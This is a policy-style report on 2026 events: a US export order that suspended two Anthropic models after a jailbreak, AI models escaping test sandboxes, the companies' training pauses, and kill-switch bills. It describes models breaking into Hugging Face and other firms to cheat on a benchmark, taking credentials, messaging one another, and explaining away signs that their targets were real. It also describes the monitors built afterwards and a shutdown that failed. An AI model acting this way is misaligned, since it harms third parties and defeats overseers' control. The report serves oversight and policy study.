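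The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm the company had taken both models offline. Amodei rang Lutnick that evening after realising the order would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### An "is-informed" letter

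Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the government does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Like CISA's emergency order after SolarWinds, the order against Anthropic was possible within hours because officials already had a procedure for it.

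The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Anthropic would need a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times (2026).

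The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in America counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in. AI News (2026) notes that such a check would have been difficult to build without intruding on their privacy. Missing even one foreign person could have exposed the company to penalties, so it closed both models to everyone.

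Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a ban could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### Was it legal?

The main legal objection is that using a model is not an export. A customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, did not count as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

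Rozenshtein, a law professor, still considered the government's position plausible. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped to build a cyberweapon might qualify. But this argument covers only particular answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

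The department could also argue that giving a foreign laboratory access to the model amounts to handing over the technology, because the laboratory could distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation is a similarly indirect way of recovering something the company never handed over.

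The order was also much broader than the military-intelligence rule it relied on. That rule covers a list of countries, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technology (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

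Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company calling the harm to its business "existential". The department lifted the order a week later, far sooner than such a case would normally reach a final judgment.

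The weakness of the legal case made little difference in the short run. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within five hours, because defying it would have risked prosecution.

### The jailbreak

Six days after the order, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that the government had published no explanation for it. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy. Any account of the reasons therefore has to rely on the order's timing, how the dispute ended, and officials' mostly anonymous statements to reporters.

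All three point to Amazon's report as the immediate cause. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest account on the record. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety by refusing to fix it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused.

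Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company distinguished this kind of narrow bypass from a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities and which no tester had yet found for Fable 5. It doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak.

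Anthropic later repeated Amazon's work on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside specialists took a similar view. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter stating that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

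The officials had some reason for caution. Amazon had shown that a safeguard could fail, and nobody could be sure in one afternoon that it would fail only on harmless tasks. But the same worry applied to other companies' models, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on them.

### The South Korean telecoms company

A day after the order, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. He relied on one unnamed source. Later reports identified the organisation as SK Telecom, a South Korean company that had received access through Project Glasswing.

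This account has some support. According to Duncan, officials had considered export controls over the matter a few weeks earlier and held off when Anthropic cut the company's access. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The order's legal basis, the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, also fits a worry about China better than a worry about a jailbreak, though officials may have chosen it because it was the most convenient rule available.

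However, SK Telecom had already lost its access when the order came, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* mentions the SK Group's large business interests in China and a stake in a Chinese state-owned carrier that it held until 2009. Those interests and the former stake are thin evidence that China's government could have used the model.

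### Senator Warner and the NSA test

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Some press coverage connected the remark to the order, including Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*.

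The connection is weak. An official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses within hours during an authorised test, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together, so the agencies did not need Warner to tell them the result. The result probably made officials more nervous about any hole in Fable 5's safeguards, but the officials who explained the order to reporters talked about Amazon, China and Anthropic's attitude instead.

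Warner cited the test to argue for faster testing of models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. He was not asking for a ban either, and in August he signed a letter criticising how the administration had handled the order.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department. Early in 2026 the department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the military, and contractors on military contracts, from using its models. No American business had received that label before. Anthropic sued on 9 March, calling the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful", according to Fortune (2026).

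Some evidence supports reading the June order as a continuation of this quarrel. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that the company had betrayed the people who wanted to give it another chance. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

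Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had played any part. Some evidence supports him. Relations had improved since April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a friendly meeting between Amodei, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 26 June only to partners the government had approved. Officials' concerns therefore went beyond Anthropic, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, received an order with criminal penalties.

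### How the explanations fit together

The jailbreak report almost certainly determined the timing. The SK Telecom affair probably explains why officials chose an export control, since they had already considered one and needed only a new reason to use it. Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts roughly this. Personal distrust may explain why officials gave Amodei an afternoon instead of a week.

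None of this fully explains why the order covered the models it did. The jailbreak was a problem with Fable 5's safeguards, so it gave little reason to include Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to chosen partners. A fear of Chinese access could explain why Mythos 5 was included, but SK Telecom had used the earlier Mythos, which the order did not cover. About 200 firms kept their access to that model, according to IBTimes UK. Officials writing in a hurry may simply have named both models Anthropic had released that week.

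### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without agreement. Tom Brown, a co-founder with more technical expertise, then took a larger role in the talks, and Amodei took a smaller one. Anthropic changed the safeguards, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, did not think they were good enough, a US official told Axios.

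On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. The classifier did not make Fable 5 immune to jailbreaks in general. Some officials had reportedly demanded such immunity, which many specialists think is impossible. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile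 with the US official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were good overall but still wanted the one gap closed.

Anthropic's promises to the government were broader. According to DW, Lutnick's letter ending the order listed promises to detect and deal with security risks, cooperate on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

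Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute, but only if the officials and the company had also agreed on the facts.

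Through the order, the government therefore gained lasting influence over Anthropic's releases in return for lifting a ban it might have struggled to defend as legal. It could get these promises quickly because the company was losing business every day the models stayed offline. Anthropic had recently filed to go public, and investors valued it at $965 billion.

### Access stopped, training did not

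The order suspended access to the two models but did not limit training. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for up to 18 days. This may have slowed some research, but no report describes a cancelled or suspended training run.

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at frontier companies. That would have stopped releases but not development, although a company that could not sell its new models might eventually run out of money to train more. Eighteen days was far too short to show whether that would happen.

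The order largely harmed customers, and may also have harmed American companies' reputation for reliability. In the August letter that Warner signed, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued that sudden, unexplained suspensions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. Other factors may have contributed to that rise, but the senators' argument shows how quickly even an access suspension becomes a question of competition with China. The senators accepted that the government might need to act against dangerous models, and asked for public standards and a way for companies to appeal.

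### The six questions

| | Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, April | The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Control over who used the model; no weights | Confidence in one of Fable 5's safeguards; no weights |
| Whose act | A small online group that included a contractor | Amazon's researchers, who were testing the model |
| Harm people could see | None | None before the shutdown, which then disrupted customers |
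| Days to the first binding act | No known binding act | 1, from Jassy's call to Lutnick's letter |
| What it stopped | Nothing | Foreign nationals' use of both models; Anthropic stopped everyone else's in order to comply |
| For how long | No stop | 18 days, or 14 for approved users of Mythos 5, until Anthropic had closed the gap and made its promises |

The government issued no order in April, when outsiders used a restricted model for at least two weeks, but a test by Amazon, a business partner, led to one overnight in June. The April group was small and easy to shut out. Fable 5 was open to the public, so anyone who learned Amazon's technique could have tried it. Officials also believed that Anthropic was refusing to act, and the company's response to the warning may have mattered as much as the flaw itself.

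## The 2026 model escapes and the companies' own pauses

The June order stopped people from using two of Anthropic's models but did not restrict its training. In response to the incidents that came to light a month later, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training for a few weeks, without any government ordering them to. Customers kept using the models already on sale.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped a closed computer environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems since April. The escapes caused most of the companies' pauses, though one of OpenAI's rules also contributed. The pauses covered only some of each company's work, and OpenAI had another escape less than a month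 after restarting its largest training run.

### Cheating on a test

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Copies of the models that got stuck found a way onto the internet without permission and looked for answers. They also left messages for one another, so copies working on different problems could share what they had found.

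A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released that month, played a smaller part. Much of the effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because most copies already had an answer that would have passed. They had read the test's published rules and kept trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version did not include.

Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they seem to have done little deliberate damage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate noticed that whenever a command to the company's cloud services could have destroyed something, the model only simulated it. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that studied the models' behaviour, attributed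 it to pursuing a high score and not to any longer-term scheme, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The attack continued even after one copy wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July. For the next three days, OpenAI apparently did not know that its own models were behind the attack. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The company disclosed what it knew quickly, but it learned very late. One of its teams had seen a model using the internet without permission in late May, and the people who dealt with related trouble on 5 July did not realize how serious it was.

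### What the models reached

At Hugging Face, the models ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials for databases, internal messaging and cloud services. OpenAI described the private data the models obtained as limited. GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test material into a public dataset.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that the models had got into four accounts at four other online services. They used two of the accounts in the attack and only read what was in the other two. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Early reports described Modal as a victim, but Hugging Face later corrected its report to say that Modal's own systems were safe.

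The models also broke into OpenAI, gaining full control of a group of research computers between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI said in August that none of this had affected its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to use Anthropic's models to defend the company, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked much of the work, so they switched to a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

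### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. On 27 July Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it told the public. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

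In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a company and gained access to several hundred rows of its working data. Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 computers, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

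An outside testing firm had left internet access open because of a misunderstanding, so Anthropic's models had not broken out of anything. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. It therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models.

That was partly fair, since the models' task was to break into something. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the code would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

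A month after the first announcement, Anthropic became more critical of its models, saying that they tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had meanwhile reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. The model had permission to use the internet in that test, so a mistake about access could not explain its behaviour.

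### What each company stopped

Both companies focused their pauses on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. This was a sensible stage to pause because they suspected that badly designed tasks had rewarded cheating. The details come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

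| Company | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of frontier models on research computers, where they could run code or reach the internet | From immediately after the incident | Each kind of work separately, under new controls |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training first |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run itself |
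| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August | Some work by 18 August, though much remained paused |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, both its own and its partners' | From 23 July; its own tests only "briefly" | Both kinds, by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most of it by 31 August; some stayed paused for review |

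Neither company's August account mentions stopping *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. OpenAI continued other research and its product work, but it deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. This was probably the most complete stop, though it applied to a single model.

The companies used the pauses to improve their monitoring. OpenAI's new system monitors a model's reasoning and actions during training and tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, a demand that continues long after the pause. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

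Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. However, on 20 July, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had described a similar but smaller step, pausing its staff's use of a new model that had worked around an approval system.

Anthropic had interrupted its own work earlier in the year too. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It made both decisions before it knew of any break-in, so a company can evidently interrupt its work to fix problems without a public incident.

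### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The pause on Astra followed from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. The framework sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards OpenAI will have in place at each. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition for cybersecurity. A model is "Critical" if it can do either of two things without human help:

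- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and write working attacks that use them; or
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below. At "Critical", the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on the model until the safeguards were ready, as the framework required.

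Of the AI cases, this comes closest to the rules for restarting reactors or weapons laboratories, because OpenAI had decided what to do before the problem arose. But the commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI itself tests the model, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk, and said that OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. Astra was out by 4 September, when Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, called it "just-released". The first model at the "Critical" level therefore reached the public at most four weeks after OpenAI first suspected that it belonged there. OpenAI did plan to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

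OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards pursued forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around that one incident, and Anthropic's checks had just failed to predict how its models would behave.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, worried more specifically that Astra could be harder to monitor. He cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Astra could solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on reading that reasoning.

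### Did the escapes cause the pauses?

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra. The order of events helps separate the two causes.

OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July, the day of its alert and more than two weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so the escape alone explains those first restrictions. The limits on Astra from 7 August followed from that conclusion instead. Astra took no part in the attack, and the framework would have required the limits even without the break-in at Hugging Face.

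The cause of the two-week training pause is less clear because OpenAI did not publish its dates. The company later wrote that the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and was meant to harden its training systems. It also listed delayed training among its responses to the incident. If the pause began in the days after 21 July, it ended before the Astra finding. The escape was therefore probably the main cause, and the Astra finding a reason to hold back the largest run for longer, since that run was for future versions of Astra.

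Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Its pause also shows how an incident at one company can stop work at another, since Anthropic might have waited months to search its records without OpenAI's disclosure.

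Both companies had begun stopping work before the open letter of 28 July, in which more than a thousand AI company employees asked for a way to slow development. The letter therefore cannot have started the pauses, although some people in the industry credited it with them. It may have made the pauses easier to extend or to talk about publicly.

### The September escape

On 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped during training. Its task was to identify the author of some writing, and it found a way to question a chatbot on the public internet. The new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff were unsure whether to pause the training, and it took them two and a half hours to stop it manually. They later found earlier attempts that the monitoring had missed. The fullest account is the Beijing News' *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (2026).

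On 26 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and testing of its newest models, and any use of them that involved outside tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this second pause directly to the escape. The second pause seems to have been broader than the first, and the reports give no end date for it.

The September escape did far less harm than the July one, but it reflects worse on OpenAI. In July the company could say it had not expected such behaviour. By September it had spent weeks preparing for it, and the improvements were not enough, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

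OpenAI was also finding older cases in its records. By mid-September it had found about 24 incidents of misbehaviour and notified dozens of outside organisations, and it still had months of searching left. Its models had tried to break into the website of the US Department of Education. In June one had entered a system connected with Australia's public health insurance, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI didn't tell the country until September. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's models had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which is hard to reconcile with the company's August statement about customer data unless the images came from a separate incident.

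### The six questions

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, April to July | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Control of several models; Hugging Face's credentials and some private data | Control of three models; credentials and some of one company's data | Control of one model |
| Whose act | The models', with no person directing the attack | The models', after people left internet access open | The model's |
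| Harm people could see | Little beyond the repairs at Hugging Face | None; two of the victims had not noticed | None |
| Days to the first binding act | No government order came before the company's own stop, which began on the day of its alert | No government order came before the company's own stop, on the day it found the first records | No government order came before the company's own pause, announced after 6 days |
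| What the company stopped | Some reinforcement learning, some tests and some uses of its models | Cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models |
| For how long | Two weeks for most of the training; until 28 August for the largest run | Several weeks, with some work still paused on 31 August | No reported end date |

The companies' pauses look less quick when timed from the escapes rather than from their discovery. Anthropic's models began entering other people's systems in April, three months before anyone at the company knew.

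### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November until at least January, a longer delay of six weeks or more. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to better protect the company's model weights and to work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.

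Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. There is some reason to doubt this, because the start-up Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems only the month before, and the summer's escapes must have influenced how the company thought about risk. But Cathedral did not reach any weights, and an immediate reaction to the escapes would have come before November. It seems reasonable to accept that no single event caused the delay, but to doubt that it would have happened after a year without such incidents.

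The delay is also the only one of these pauses for which Anthropic or OpenAI cited the risk of stolen weights as one reason. Anthropic delayed before any known theft, which gave it time to improve its security before the next model existed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He preferred to slow down. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

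### Restraint, or too little to matter?

The companies gave something up by pausing, which makes it less likely that they did it only for good publicity. They were competing for customers and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars each. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work left.

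Sceptics could answer that the companies gave up far less by pausing training. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and both companies kept selling their existing models throughout. OpenAI released its most dangerous model so far within days of restarting its largest training run. Gizmodo argued that calls for a slowdown let the companies look like champions of safety without doing much. The Beijing News pointed out that the companies asking everyone to slow down were the ones in the lead.

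The pauses were fairly well targeted at the known faults, which were in testing and reinforcement learning. Stopping product work would not have fixed those faults, and stopping nearly everything can be expensive, as it was at Los Alamos in 2004. But pauses of a few weeks at two companies could do very little to give safety research time to catch up with the models' abilities.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic approved their own restarts, whereas at Los Alamos a federal official had to approve the restart of riskier work. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published their study of OpenAI's models two days before the company restarted its largest run. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning while it was still planning an outside review. An independent reviewer might not have prevented the September escape, but could have asked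 whether the automatic shutdown worked.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses "a good first step". He wanted all the frontier companies to slow down in ways that outsiders could predict and check, instead of each deciding alone when to pause. He also thought that serious preventive controls were still missing. Anthropic said much the same about the need for coordination, which it has a practical reason to want because a company that stops alone cannot make its competitors wait.

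## What governments did next, and who can order a halt

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause some of their own work in 2026, but by early December no American law clearly gave any official the power to order such a pause. Members of Congress had introduced several bills that would let the government shut down a dangerous model, but none had passed. The federal government's strongest tool was still the kind of export control letter the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic in June. The European Union could already restrict or recall a model, though only in its own market.

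Nearly all of these existing and proposed powers concern the use or release of a model, so a company under an order could usually keep training its next one. Probably none of the triggers in the American proposals would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and a quiet theft of weights would probably not meet any of them either.

### Washington from June to December

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the administration as having reversed course towards evaluating models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the order should go further and wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (10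 June 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models, with fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. On 12 June the government blocked two of Anthropic's models under rules written for other purposes.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act, from three Republicans and three Democrats, is a broader plan for federal oversight of frontier developers.

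The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a printing date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the attack. The break-in did not inspire the bill, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) connected the two. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had drawn it from a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). As in Kingdon's account of policy windows, the incident brought attention to proposals that already existed. Lieu had done something similar in 2017, when he sponsored the PATCH Act five days after WannaCry.

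"Pacing the Frontier", the AI company employees' open letter of 28 July, was not binding, but it made a slowdown harder to dismiss as an idea held only by outsiders. Further incidents in August kept up the pressure. In a 6 August interview republished by his office (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said Congress had to pass his bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies. Later that month, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee take up the bill in September. He evidently thought the original text did not deal with escapes well enough.

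The Senate worked on its own bill. Semafor reported in September that a draft by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar was the only one with a real chance of passing before 2027. Klobuchar spoke broadly of the risks from AI systems. Cruz described the bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That scope would leave out model escapes and stolen weights unless somebody used the model for such a weapon.

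The senators were close to introducing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the news service Newsquawk. The dispute was reportedly about whether the bill should only require companies to disclose risks, or also give the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions against them. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups objected from the other direction, because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Cruz, who chairs the committee that handles most technology bills, also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board.

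Trump preferred a voluntary agreement, and by mid-October he had announced a pact with AI executives called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a description of the pact as "morally binding" and says it relies largely on companies policing themselves. Amodei mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, apparently the same agreement or part of it, which advocated letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. That could be a useful safeguard, but the accord was not legally binding, because a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

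On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The draft would let the government stop a model only in extreme cases, and only through a judge. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives a full summary.

The November elections changed the prospects for all these bills. Republicans had controlled both chambers of Congress, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI development were growing. But the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Supporters would have to start again with new members, though they could reuse the texts.

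Four and a half months without a law is not especially long, since the Atomic Energy Act and the Bioterrorism Act both took longer. The Transportation Security Administration acted much faster after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, but it already had the power to issue emergency rules. No agency had a comparable power over AI companies when OpenAI's models escaped.

### What American law already allowed

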